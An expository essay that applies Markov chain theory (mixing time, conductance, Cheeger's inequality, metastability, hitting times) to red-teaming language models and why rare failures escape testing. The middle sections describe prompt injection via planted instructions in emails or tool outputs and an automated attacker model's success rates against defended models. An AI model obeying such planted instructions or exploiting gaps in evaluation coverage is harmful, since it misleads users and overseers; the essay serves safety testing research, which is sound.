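# Mixing time and the search for rare failures in AI red-teaming

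## Red-teaming as a walk through prompts

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make an AI system fail. The name comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. For a large language model, the inputs are mostly prompts, the text that a user or another program gives the model. A failure is whatever the tester decides to count as one, such as instructions for making a poison gas, a private file sent to a stranger, or an answer that runs on without end.

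Much of red-teaming is search: a tester tries a prompt, looks at the response, changes the prompt and tries again. If the changes are small and random, the search is a random walk. A central quantity in the theory of random walks is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the starting point no longer matters. A tester who stops far short of the mixing time may have seen little beyond prompts similar to the first.

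### Why tests miss failures that users meet

Scale is the simplest reason. Suppose a model fails on one request in ten million. A billion requests then bring 100 failures on average, while a test of 10,000 requests has about one chance in a thousand of showing even one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day. They write the chance of at least one failure in n requests as

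1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ, the elicitation probability of request i, is the chance that a response to it shows the bad behaviour. With every pᵢ at one in ten million, the formula gives 0.01% for a thousand requests and near certainty for a billion.

Much bigger tests run into the same arithmetic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real past conversations with one OpenAI model and have its successor, not yet released, write the next reply. They concede that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. (The chance is a little under 10%.)

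Developers also deliberately train models to make failures rare. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a freshly trained model often produces undesirable outputs, which further training and guardrails then push into the tails of the distribution. As a result, fewer users and testers encounter those outputs.

All these calculations assume that test prompts and user prompts come from the same distribution. When they don't, a test can miss even common failures.

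### Prompt space, behaviour space and the failure region

Prompt space is the set of inputs a tester could give the system. It is finite, since a model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary and accepts a limited number at once, but it is far too large to test in full. With T tokens in the vocabulary and room for K of them in the input, there are about T^K possible inputs. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, that is more than 10^9,600. Nearly all of them are gibberish that no ordinary user will type, though an attacker might.

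Behaviour space is the set of kinds of response or conduct, such as refusing, answering correctly or repeating one phrase forever. It is much smaller than prompt space, because a huge number of prompts lead to each kind. The tester chooses how finely to divide it.

The failure region, written A, is the set of prompts on which the system fails by a stated test. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) score each response for severity and count every response at or above a fixed threshold as a failure. One of their scores is the number of tokens in the response, and under that score A contains the prompts that produce extremely long answers. They also make the model pick its most probable token at every step, so each prompt has exactly one response. A model in ordinary use picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can fail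 on one run and pass on another. A then needs a further convention, such as including only prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some level.

### Ways to search, and who uses them

A tester can draw prompts independently from some distribution. The deployment simulation at OpenAI samples user turns uniformly from recent traffic, so the sample closely approximates the deployment distribution, the distribution of inputs the system will receive in use. Independent draws are good for measuring how often something happens. With this method, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between models, against 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts, on the categories that both methods cover. But the number of hits is proportional to the size of A under the distribution, and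 a near miss does not inform the next draw.

In a walk, each new prompt is a changed version of the last one, so a tester who has come close to a failure stays near it for a while. But because successive prompts resemble each other, a thousand steps may provide far less information than a thousand independent draws.

The remaining option is an attacker who keeps a record of all earlier attempts and uses it to plan the next one. Human testers do this, but slowly. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announces an attacker model of the same name, argues for automation because exercises with people take a long time to design and run, and yield too few examples to train a more robust model.

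The easy way to automate red-teaming is to ask an existing language model for attacks. In their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues gave a model one fixed instruction per dangerous substance and sampled 100,000 queries from it. Each query is sampled separately, so these are again independent draws, but from a distribution weighted heavily towards harmful requests.

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced on July 15, 2026, sends a prompt, reads the response and uses it to write the next attempt. OpenAI trained it by self-play reinforcement learning. The attacker earned reward for causing a valid failure, while a group of defender models, trained at the same time, earned reward for resisting the attacks and finishing their own tasks. GPT-Red specializes in prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in an email, a web page or a tool's output in the hope that the model will obey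 it. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios that were not part of its training, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

That comparison counts scenarios broken, so it does not measure which attacker got more out of each attempt. A more relevant result for search is that an early version of GPT-Red found a new class of direct injection that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. So a failure can be nearly certain on the right prompts and still go unseen until a search finds them. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, after which only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate applies to GPT-Red's distribution of prompts, and an attacker that chooses prompts differently could get a different rate. OpenAI plans to keep human and third-party red-teaming alongside the automated kind.

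Some searches fit the mathematical definition of a random walk. They use one fixed random rule to change the prompt and another to keep or reject the change. So far, these searches seem to be mainly a research tool for estimating how rare a failure is.

### A Markov chain with three prompts

A Markov chain is a random process that moves among a set of states, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. The transition probability P(x, y) is the chance that a chain at x moves to y in the next step.

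Take a prompt space with only three prompts, a, b and c, of which c makes the model fail. The tester's random edits give these transition probabilities:

| Current prompt | Next is a | Next is b | Next is c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| c | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Each row adds up to 1. No single edit turns a into c, so a walk from a must pass through b to reach c. After one step from a, the chances of being at a, b and c are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. After two steps they are 0.83, 0.16 and 0.01, after ten about 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08, and after twenty about 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

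The chances settle at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This is the stationary distribution, written π, which another step leaves unchanged. For example, the chance of being at prompt a after another step is 0.6 × 0.9 from staying there plus 0.3 × 0.2 from moving there from b, which is still 0.6. In the long run the walk spends 10% of its time on the failing prompt, wherever it started.

Two conditions guarantee this convergence in a finite chain. The walk must be able to get from every state to every other in some number of steps. It must also not cycle through groups of states in a fixed order. For example, a walk around a ring of six states that moves one place every time alternates between odd and even positions. A small chance of staying in place at each step prevents this cycling.

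The example has one more useful property. In equilibrium the walk goes from a to b in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of all steps, and from b to a in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. Between b and c the traffic is 3% each way. A chain in which this balance holds for every pair of states,

π(x)P(x, y) = π(y)P(y, x),

is reversible: nobody could tell a recording of it in equilibrium from the same recording played backwards. Not every chain is like this. Put the three prompts on a ring and let the walk go clockwise with probability 0.9 and anticlockwise with 0.1. It spends a third of its time on each prompt, but the recording now has an obvious direction.

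Even GPT-Red's search is a Markov chain if the state includes the full record of its attempts. But because that record only grows, the search never returns to an earlier state and has no stationary distribution to approach. Mixing-time theory is therefore much more useful for searches with little memory than for those with a lot.

### The Metropolis–Hastings rule

In the example, we started with the transition probabilities and derived π from them. A tester usually wants to decide first which prompts deserve the most attention, and then find a walk that visits those prompts most often. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm builds such a walk. It needs a target distribution π and a proposal, which is any random rule for changing the current prompt into a candidate (called a mutation operator in evolutionary search). We write q(x, y) for the chance that the rule turns x into y. One step from the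 current prompt x goes as follows.

1. Draw a candidate y with the proposal.
2. Compute the ratio R = π(y)q(y, x) / (π(x)q(x, y)).
3. Move to y with probability min(1, R).
4. Otherwise stay at x, and count x once more.

Suppose the target is again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the proposal now picks one of the other two prompts by a coin toss. The two q's are equal and cancel. For a move from a to c, R is 0.1/0.6, so the walk accepts one time in six. For a move from c to a, R is 6, so the walk always accepts. In equilibrium, the probability flow from a to c is 0.6 × ½ × ⅙ = 0.05, and the flow from c to a is 0.1 × ½ × 1 = 0.05. The chain is reversible and has the intended stationary distribution. Prompts a and c, which were two edits apart before, are now neighbours because the proposal determines which prompts are adjacent.

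The q's matter when the rule proposes an edit more often than its reverse. Suppose the rule turns x into y with probability 0.4 and y into x with probability 0.1, and the walk should spend equal time at both prompts. Then R is 0.25 for the move from x to y, and the walk rejects three quarters of those proposals.

The calculation uses only the ratio π(y)/π(x), so the tester can give each prompt a weight without adding up the weights of 10^9,600 prompts to turn them into probabilities. A natural weight is the prompt's ordinary probability multiplied by a factor that grows as its response comes closer to failure, which gives a tilted distribution. The walk moves widely among prompts when the tilt is mild, but when it is extreme, the walk hardly ever accepts a worse prompt and behaves like hill climbing, which may get stuck at a local maximum.

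The guarantee concerns the long run, and a real search starts somewhere. In the first chain above, ten steps after a start at c the chance of being at c is still about 15%, whereas after a start at a it is 8%. At twenty steps the figures are 10.6% and 9.8%. Statisticians therefore discard the early part of a walk, the burn-in. *Choosing the right MCMC sampler* (2026), *Choosing the right MCMC sampler* (2026)

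A benchmark of sampling methods explains that early samples are discarded because the starting conditions strongly influence them. For a red team, this matters only when estimating failure rates. A failure found on the third step is still real and worth keeping.

### Three chains that are easy to confuse

Language models give rise to several Markov chains, and a theorem about one of them can look like a theorem about another.

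*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a model generating text as a Markov chain whose states are all the token sequences that fit in its context window. Each step appends a token, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. The paper proves that this chain has a unique stationary distribution. How fast the chain converges depends on temperature, which sets how random the choice of token is. In a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, convergence took about 300 steps at the ordinary temperature of 1 and about 30 at temperature 2. At 0.2, the chain had not converged after a million steps. These figures measure how long the prompt keeps influencing the generated text, not how fast a tester explores the space of possible prompts.

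Each state in the tester's walk is a whole prompt. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a Metropolis–Hastings walk that favours inputs more likely to trigger a rare output, then reweights the results to recover the original probability. Eshra and colleagues walk through lists of numbers that a fixed map converts into prompts. They change the numbers slightly at random, query the model, and return to the previous list if the response falls below the current severity threshold.

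A walk over completions keeps the prompt fixed. Dorman and colleagues cut a model's answer at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. They studied how often a small model trained on children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. This kind of walk finds rare answers to a single prompt, while the tester's walk searches for prompts that lead to bad answers. Both kinds of search matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues object in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that current safety evaluations concentrate on harmful inputs and disregard the randomness of the output.

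Each step of the tester's walk includes a run of the text-generating chain, because the model has to respond before anyone can score the prompt. The two chains still have separate mixing times. A model whose text quickly stops depending on its prompt may still have a prompt space that takes a tester a very long time to cross.

No published work appears to connect mixing time and red-teaming explicitly. The closest is *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026), which proves bounds on the mixing time of a walk that rewrites a sentence one token at a time. It also deals with traps, which are groups of sentences that the walk seldom leaves. This walk closely resembles a tester's random edits, but its stationary distribution comes from the language model's own word choices, and the paper does not consider a failure region that the walk must find. The argument here therefore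 combines theorems from probability theory, walks from statistical physics and language-model research, and failures from safety testing.

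## Mixing time and bottlenecks

The walk on the three prompts a, b and c came close to its stationary distribution within about twenty steps. Walks on larger spaces can take far longer, usually because they seldom leave some part of the space. To make this precise, we need a measure of how far a walk is from its stationary distribution.

### Total variation distance and mixing time

The total variation distance between two distributions μ and ν is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of states:

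‖μ − ν‖ = max over all sets S of |μ(S) − ν(S)|.

The total variation distance also equals half the sum of |μ(x) − ν(x)| over all states x, which is easier to compute. If the chain starts at a, then after ten steps its chances of being at a, b and c differ from their long-run values by about 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02, so the distance is about 0.04. If it starts at c, the distance after ten steps is still about 0.11.

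d(t) is the distance between π and the chain's distribution after t steps from the worst possible start. The mixing time t_mix(ε) is the first t at which d(t) is at most ε. In the example, the worst start is c, from which the distance is 0.256 after six steps and 0.207 after seven, so t_mix(1/4) is 7.

When people write t_mix without an ε, they usually mean t_mix(1/4). The choice of 1/4 is arbitrary, as Levin and Peres acknowledge in *Markov Chains and Mixing Times*, but ε must be below 1/2. If a space consists of two equal halves with no connection between them, a walk can spread perfectly over its own half and still stay at a distance of exactly 1/2 from π forever. With ε below 1/2, such a walk never counts as mixed. For a walk that does mix, the distance after k mixing times is at most (2ε)^k. With ε = 1/4 this bound is 1/2^k, so the distance is below 0.001 after ten mixing times.

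A distance of 1/4 is very coarse for a red team, because a walk at that distance may still have no chance of being in a failure region that has 1% of the stationary probability. The distance falls below 1% after seven mixing times and below one in a million after twenty, so the added precision takes few extra steps if t_mix is small. Even a walk that mixes well, though, needs time to hit a small set.

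### Conductance

A very large space can mix quickly. For example, there are about 10^616 strings of 2,048 zeros and ones. A bound in Levin and Peres's book implies that a walk on these strings mixes in fewer than 10,000 steps if each step picks a random position and fills it by a coin toss. A space can also mix quickly when each state has few neighbours. There are arbitrarily large graphs, called expanders, in which every vertex has only three neighbours and the mixing time grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of vertices.

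What does slow a walk down is a set that it has trouble leaving. The conductance of a set S is

Φ(S) = (sum of π(x)P(x, y) over all x in S and y outside S) / π(S).

The numerator is the share of all steps, in equilibrium, that lead out of S. Dividing it by π(S) gives the chance that a walk now in S leaves at the next step, which is how *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) describes conductance. In the three-prompt chain, 6% of all steps lead from b to a, and b and c together have probability 0.4, so the set {b, c} has conductance 0.06/0.4 = 0.15.

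The conductance of the whole chain, Φ*, is the smallest Φ(S) among sets with π(S) at most 1/2. The limit is needed because a set that contains almost all the probability always has low conductance. In the example, the qualifying sets are {b}, {c} and {b, c}, with conductances 0.3, 0.3 and 0.15, so Φ* = 0.15.

Low conductance forces slow mixing:

t_mix ≥ 1/(4Φ*).

In the proof, the walk starts from the equilibrium distribution π restricted to S. At each step, the probability that it leaves S for the first time is at most Φ(S), so after t steps it is outside S with probability at most tΦ(S). This is an average over starting states in S, so from at least one of them the walk is in S after t steps with probability at least 1 − tΦ(S). Since π(S) is at most 1/2, the walk's distance from π is then at least 1/2 − tΦ(S), which stays above 1/4 until t reaches 1/(4Φ(S)).

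This argument requires only the two conditions under which a finite chain converges, not reversibility or any other special property. Finding a single set with low conductance is enough to prove that the walk mixes slowly, whereas a proof of fast mixing has to rule out every such set.

### The dumbbell

Suppose two complete graphs of 1,000 vertices each are joined by one edge. In a complete graph, every vertex has an edge to every other vertex. At each step, a random walk moves along a random edge from its current vertex. Its stationary probability at each vertex is proportional to the vertex's degree, which is the number of edges it has.

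Each side has 1,000 vertices with 999 edges each, plus one end of the bridge, for a total degree of 999,001. Only the bridge leads to the other side, so Φ is 1/999,001 and the walk needs at least about 250,000 steps to mix.

The crossing time follows from two equations. Let g be the expected number of steps to reach the far side from the vertex at the bridge, and h the expected number from any other vertex on the same side. An ordinary vertex leads to the bridge vertex with probability 1/999 and otherwise to another ordinary vertex, so

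h = 1 + (998/999)h + (1/999)g, which gives h = g + 999.

From the bridge vertex, the walk crosses with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise goes back among the ordinary vertices:

g = 1 + (999/1,000)h.

The solution is g = 999,001 and h = 1,000,000. Both are about a million because the walk takes about a thousand steps to reach the bridge's endpoint, and from there it crosses the bridge one time in a thousand.

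The far side is hard for this walk to reach, but it is not rare, since it makes up half of the space. A tester who drew vertices independently and uniformly would land there after two draws on average.

A complete graph on all 2,000 vertices would have no bottleneck. After one step the walk is equally likely to be at any of the other 1,999 vertices, so its distance from equilibrium is 1/2,000. Adding far fewer edges to the dumbbell also helps. If every vertex has one edge to a partner on the far side, there are 1,000 bridges instead of one, and the expected crossing time drops from a million steps to a thousand.

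Bottlenecks can be much harder to see than the bridge in the dumbbell. Levin and Peres discuss walks on colourings of a star. One such star has a centre and 100 outer points. Each point has one of three colours, and no outer point may share the centre's colour. At each step the walk picks one of the 101 points at random and gives it a random colour from those allowed. Any colouring can become any other in at most 201 well-chosen steps. But the centre can only change colour when all 100 outer points have the same colour, which has probability 1/2^99 in equilibrium. The set of colourings with a red centre therefore has conductance 1/(101 × 2^100), and the walk needs more than 10^31 steps to mix.

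Prompts could plausibly have a similar structure. Replacing the words of a French prompt one at a time will eventually produce an English one, but the prompts in between mix the two languages, and a walk that favours natural text will seldom accept them. We would need to measure how often a walk over real text gets trapped this way.

### The spectral gap

Conductance describes a single obstacle. The spectral gap describes the chain's slowest approach to equilibrium, whatever causes it.

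Suppose a function f assigns a number f(x) to each state x. If the expected value of f after one step is λ times its current value, wherever the walk is, then f is an eigenvector of the chain (also called an eigenfunction) and λ is its eigenvalue. In the three-prompt chain, one eigenvector has the values 1, −1 and −3 at a, b and c. From a, the expected next value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. From b and c it is −0.8 and −2.4, so the eigenvalue is 0.8. The chain's other eigenvalues are 1, for the constant function, and 0.5.

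In a reversible chain all eigenvalues are real numbers between −1 and 1. The difference between the walk's distribution and π is a sum of patterns, one for each eigenvalue other than the top one, and at every step each pattern shrinks by the factor λ. The pattern that belongs to the second-largest eigenvalue λ₂ usually lasts longest. The spectral gap is

γ = 1 − λ₂,

and 1/γ is called the relaxation time. The example has a gap of 0.2 and a relaxation time of five steps.

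An eigenvalue close to −1 is also a problem because its pattern flips sign at each step and hardly shrinks, as in the walk around the ring of six. The standard remedy is to make the walk lazy, so that it stays where it is with probability at least 1/2 at every step. No eigenvalue is then negative. According to Lee (2019), in *Eigenvalues, expansion, and rapid mixing*, this increases the mixing time by a factor of 2.

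For a chain that is both reversible and lazy, the gap bounds the mixing time from both sides:

(1/γ − 1) ln(1/(2ε)) ≤ t_mix(ε) ≤ (1/γ) ln(1/(ε π_min)),

where π_min is the smallest stationary probability of any state. The three-prompt chain qualifies, since it stays in place with probability 0.7 or more. With ε = 1/4 the bounds are 2.8 and 18.4 steps, on either side of the true value of 7.

### Cheeger's inequality

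Gap and conductance are related by Cheeger's inequality, which holds for reversible chains:

Φ*²/2 ≤ γ ≤ 2Φ*.

The right-hand side means a bottleneck makes the gap small. The left-hand side is more surprising, since it means a small gap always comes from a set with fairly low conductance. In the example, the three terms are 0.011, 0.2 and 0.3.

If a chain is not reversible, its eigenvalues can be complex, and the gap needs a more general definition. *Markov chain comparison* proves that this gap is still at least Φ*²/8. But the same work describes a chain whose gap is only of order 1/t_mix², so a tiny gap in a non-reversible chain does not prove that mixing is equally slow.

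Combining Cheeger's inequality with the upper bound from the gap gives a bound that uses conductance alone. *Rapidly Mixing Markov Chains* (2016), a survey, states it for reversible, lazy chains that start at x:

mixing time from x ≤ (2/Φ*²)(ln(1/π(x)) + ln(1/ε)).

This upper bound is often far above the lower bound 1/(4Φ*), mostly because it depends on the square of Φ*. Neither side of Cheeger's inequality can be improved much in general, because some chains come close to each side. For example, a lazy walk around a ring of 2,000 places and the coin-toss walk on strings of 1,000 zeros and ones both have a Φ* of exactly 1/2,000, but the spectral gap is about 1/405,000 for the ring and 1/1,000 for the strings.

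| Walk | Φ* | Lower bound 1/(4Φ*) | Mixing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph, 2,000 vertices | about 1/2 | less than 1 | 1 |
| Strings of 1,000 zeros and ones | 1/2,000 | 500 | under 4,300 |
| Ring of 2,000 places, lazy | 1/2,000 | 500 | over 280,000 |
| Dumbbell, 2 × 1,000 vertices | 1/999,001 | about 250,000 | about 350,000 |

The walk on the ring is slow even though the ring has no bottleneck. It often reverses direction, so it takes about n² steps to cover a distance of n places. Conductance measures only how hard it is to leave a set and does not account for the time a walk spends wandering inside it.

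The logarithm also widens the range between the bounds. If π is uniform over the 10^9,600 possible inputs to GPT-3, ln(1/π_min) is about 22,000, so even an exact value of the spectral gap would leave the mixing time uncertain by a factor of tens of thousands. The dumbbell shows how wide the combined range can be. Making its walk lazy halves Φ*, and the two conductance bounds then allow a mixing time anywhere between 500,000 and 72 trillion steps. The actual mixing time is about 700,000 steps. Even a tester who knew the conductance of a prompt space would therefore have a reliable minimum for the length of the search, but no useful maximum.

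### Metastability

Suppose a tester runs the ordinary dumbbell walk for 10,000 steps from a vertex on the left. The walk has about a 99% chance of never crossing the bridge. If it stays on the left, it visits each vertex there about ten times and very probably misses none, and the first half of the record looks just like the second half. The walk appears to have settled by any check that uses only this record, but its distance from equilibrium is still about 0.49.

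This is called metastability. A distribution is metastable if a walk that starts from it stays close to it for a long time, even though it is not the stationary distribution. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) gives this definition and also defines the pseudo-mixing time, the time a walk from a given part of the space takes to get close to the metastable distribution. On the left side of the dumbbell, the pseudo-mixing time is one step, while the true mixing time is about 350,000 steps.

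A walk's starting point can greatly affect how settled it looks. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) gives an example with only three states, a hub and two sides. From either side, the walk moves to the hub with a small probability δ and otherwise stays put. From the hub, it stays with probability δ and otherwise moves to one of the two sides with equal probability. A walk that starts at the hub reaches exact equilibrium after one step, but with δ = 0.001, a walk that starts on a side needs about 700 steps to come within 1/4 of it. Two testers who started on opposite sides would notice at once that their records disagree, but they would need to know about both sides to choose those starting points.

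Examining a single walk more closely reveals little about whether it has mixed. *Locally Stationary Distributions* (2024) shows that at most moments in a long run of a reversible chain, whether or not it has mixed, the distribution barely changes from one step to the next, so the averages of bounded quantities barely change either. The traffic between neighbouring states is also roughly balanced, as it would be in equilibrium. A flat failure rate over many steps is therefore weak evidence that a red team's walk has seen the whole space.

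Moderately slow mixing can occur without a trap, as the ring shows, but extremely slow mixing requires one, at least in reversible chains. *Discrete distributions are learnable from metastable samples* (2024) considers systems of n variables in which each step changes at most one, and calls mixing slow when the mixing time grows exponentially with n. It uses Cheeger's inequality to prove that any slow-mixing reversible chain of this kind has a strongly metastable distribution. The proof works despite the square in the inequality because the square root of an exponentially small number is still exponentially small.

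Times this long are normal when a walk has to cross a barrier with little randomness. *Mixing of metastable diffusion processes with Gibbs invariant distribution* (2024) studies continuous processes that drift towards a stable point while small random shocks push them around. Moving from one stable point to another takes time of order e^(D/s), where s is the noise strength and D depends on the height of the barrier. Halving the noise squares that time, so a wait of a thousand steps becomes one of a million. A tester who tilts the target distribution harder towards failure may face similarly long waits if reaching a different kind of failure requires passing through less effective prompts.

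### Finding a bottleneck when the graph is known

Finding the worst bottleneck by brute force is infeasible even in the dumbbell, because there are more than 10^601 ways to divide its 2,000 vertices into two groups. The eigenvector for λ₂ narrows these to 1,999 candidates.

We can find this eigenvector by giving every vertex a random number, then several times replacing each number with the average over the vertex's neighbours and subtracting the overall mean, weighted by π. Each round multiplies each eigenvector's component by its eigenvalue, so the non-constant eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value comes to dominate. In a lazy chain, that eigenvalue is always λ₂. The dumbbell is an easy case because λ₂ is about 0.999998 and all eigenvalues below it are within about 0.002 of zero. After a few rounds, the numbers are almost constant on each side, positive on one and negative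 on the other.

The next step, the sweep, sorts the vertices by their numbers and cuts the list after the first vertex, then after the second, and so on. For each cut, it computes the conductance of the part with less stationary probability, and it keeps the cut with the lowest conductance. In the dumbbell, this cut separates the positive numbers from the negative ones and severs only the bridge. In the three-prompt chain, the numbers 1, −1 and −3 put the prompts in the order a, b, c. The sweep compares {b, c} with {c} and correctly picks {b, c}.

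For a reversible chain, the best cut the sweep finds has a conductance of at most √(2γ), and therefore at most 2√Φ*. This bound follows from Levin and Peres's proof of Cheeger's inequality. The sweep may miss the worst bottleneck, but if a severe one exists, it will find one that is at least fairly severe.

These calculations require a list of the vertices and edges with their transition probabilities, and each round of averaging goes through the whole list. This is easy for the dumbbell's 999,001 edges but impossible for 10^9,600 prompts.

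Local clustering, the subject of *Approximating the Expansion Profile and Almost Optimal Local Graph Clustering* (2012), explores outwards from one vertex instead of reading the whole graph. But it still has to look up neighbours. If neighbouring prompts differ by one token, a prompt with 2,048 positions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens can have about 100 million neighbours. If the walk accepts or rejects a prompt according to the model's response, finding the transition probabilities for one prompt could take 100 million queries.

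A tester can instead build a small graph from the prompts a walk has already visited and run the sweep on that. This may well reveal bottlenecks between regions the walk has reached. But the record of 10,000 steps on the left of the dumbbell will almost certainly contain neither the bridge nor any vertex beyond it, so no calculation on that record can reveal them.

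## Rare regions and separated regions

The far side of the dumbbell is hard to reach, but it holds half of the stationary probability. The failures that worry testers usually hold far less. To tell whether a red team misses these rare failures because its walk mixes slowly, and whether a faster-mixing walk would find them, we need to know how long a walk takes to reach a small set.

The hitting time of a set A, written τ_A, is the number of steps until the walk first enters A. If A is the failure region, τ_A is the number of edits until the first failure. Two properties of A can make τ_A long, and a region can have either one without the other. A region is rare if π(A) is small, and it is separated if it lies behind a bottleneck.

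### Mixing time and large sets

Let T(α) be the largest expected hitting time over all starting states and all sets A with π(A) at least α. Working independently, Oliveira (2012), in *Mixing and hitting times for finite Markov chains*, and Peres and Sousi (2013), in *Mixing times are hitting times of large sets*, proved that for any α below 1/2,

c·T(α) ≤ t_mix ≤ C·T(α)

for every reversible, lazy chain. The constants c and C depend on α but not on the chain. In the dumbbell, for example, T(0.4) is about a million steps and the mixing time about 350,000. (Making the walk lazy doubles both.)

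David Aldous showed in 1982 that the mixing time equals, up to constants, the largest value of π(A) times the expected hitting time of A, over all sets A, however small. The newer theorem shows that large sets are enough to determine the mixing time up to constants, although Aldous's result seemed to make it depend on tiny ones.

The theorem fails for α above 1/2. A set with more than half of the stationary probability must have vertices on both sides of the dumbbell, so a walk can reach it within about a thousand steps without crossing the bridge. Griffiths, Kang and colleagues (2012) proved the remaining case, α = 1/2, in *Tight inequalities among set hitting times in Markov chains*.

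The theorem also depends on reversibility. Suppose a walk on a ring of 2,000 places stays put half of the time and otherwise moves clockwise nine times in ten. It drifts all the way around the ring in about 5,000 steps, so it reaches any given place within 5,000 steps on average. But it takes about 560,000 steps to mix, because its position after a fixed number of steps remains fairly predictable for a long time. For chains like this, the theorem holds only if we look at the walk at a random time instead of a fixed one. The laziness condition excludes walks that almost alternate between two groups of states, which can reach every large set quickly and still mix slowly. A tester can meet both conditions by using a lazy Metropolis–Hastings walk.

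The short half of the proof bounds the expected hitting time in terms of the mixing time. Suppose π(A) is at least α. After t_mix(α/2) steps, the walk is in A with probability at least α/2, wherever it started. If it has not hit A by then, it hits A in the next t_mix(α/2) steps with probability at least α/2, and so on. The expected number of blocks of t_mix(α/2) steps is therefore at most 2/α, so the expected hitting time is at most (2/α)·t_mix(α/2).

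For the other half, suppose that a walk from x is still far from equilibrium at time t, so its chance of being in some set A is less than π(A) by more than α. Call a state good if a walk from there has a chance of at least π(A) − α of being in A at time t. The good states together have stationary probability at least α. If they had less, the average chance over equilibrium starts would be below π(A), but by stationarity it is exactly π(A). If the walk from x reached a good state quickly, it would then have that state's higher chance of ending up in A, which contradicts the shortfall. So the good states form a large set that the walk takes a time comparable to t to reach.

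This argument has a gap, because a walk that arrives after s steps has only t − s steps left. Peres and Sousi close the gap with an idea they credit to Oded Schramm. They stop the walk at a random time, with the same small chance of stopping at every step, so the time left on arrival has the same distribution as the total time. They then need reversibility to get from the random time back to a fixed one. Oliveira instead picks a random set from a nested sequence, built so that the walk's first state in the chosen set has exactly the distribution π.

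So a slowly mixing walk takes a long time to find at least one large region. But α in this theorem is a number like 1/4, and the constants get worse as α shrinks, so a failure region with a stationary probability of one in ten million needs a separate argument.

### Bounds for small sets

A walk in equilibrium is in A with probability π(A) at every moment. Adding up these probabilities for the start and the next t steps gives

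P(τ_A ≤ t) ≤ (t + 1)π(A).

This holds for every chain, however fast it mixes. If π(A) is one in ten million, a walk that starts in equilibrium needs at least about 5 million steps for an even chance of finding A. Independent draws from π need about 6.9 million. At best, the walk does slightly better than independent draws because it can avoid repeating itself. For example, a walk that only goes clockwise around a ring visits every place once before it returns to any.

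The bound applies to an average over equilibrium starts, so a search with a lucky or well-informed start can find a failure faster. For example, a tester who begins one edit away from a failure may find it at once.

The bound in the other direction holds from any start. Repeating the argument with blocks, this time with α = π(A), gives

expected τ_A ≤ (2/π(A))·t_mix(π(A)/2).

Suppose the mixing time is 1,000 steps and π(A) is again one in ten million. Since the distance from π at least halves with every mixing time, t_mix(π(A)/2) is at most 25,000 steps, and the bound is 500 billion. Griffiths and colleagues allow an improvement. They prove that T(α) is at most T(1/2)/α for any chain and any α below 1/2. The argument with blocks shows that T(1/2) is at most 4t_mix, and together these give

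expected τ_A ≤ 4t_mix/π(A),

or 40 billion steps in the example.

Both the lower and the upper bound grow as A gets rarer, but only the upper bound depends on the mixing time. If the tester found a walk that mixed in a single step, the upper bound would drop to 40 million and the lower bound would stay at 5 million. Fast mixing therefore rules out the worst delays, but the search is still long because A is still rare.

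Griffiths and colleagues show that, in the limit, T(α)/T(1/2), which measures how much longer a walk can take to find a smaller target, can follow any decreasing curve that equals 1 at α = 1/2 and stays at or below 1/α. The complete graph and the ring lie near the two extremes. In a complete graph of 2,000 vertices, a walk finds a given half of the vertices in about two steps and a given single vertex in 1,999. On a ring of 2,000 places, an ordinary walk may need about 250,000 steps to find a given half and a million to find a given place. Making the target a thousand times smaller therefore multiplies the time by about a thousand in the complete graph but only by four on the ring, where most of the delay comes from the walk's slow movement. The mixing time alone doesn't give a tester a good estimate of how long it will take to find a small region.

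### Kac's formula and a small region behind one edge

Perhaps the most natural estimate comes from Kac's formula. The return time to A is the number of steps until a walk that is now in A is next in A. Levin and Peres prove that if the walk starts from π restricted to A, then

mean return time to A = 1/π(A).

The formula is exact and requires neither reversibility nor laziness. But a tester can be badly wrong to infer from A's stationary probability of one in 10,000 that the walk will run into A about every 10,000 steps.

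For example, suppose a single edge joins a complete graph A, with 100 vertices, to another complete graph with 10,000. The vertices of A have a total degree of 100 × 99 + 1 = 9,901, out of 99,999,902 for the whole graph. So π(A) is about 1/10,100, and the mean return time to A is about 10,100 steps.

Now start the walk just outside, at the large part's end of the bridge. Let g be the expected number of steps to enter A from there, and h the expected number from any other vertex of the large part. As in the dumbbell,

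h = g + 9,999 and g = 1 + (9,999/10,000)h,

which gives g = 99,990,001. The walk is one edge away from A, and it needs about 100 million steps to get in.

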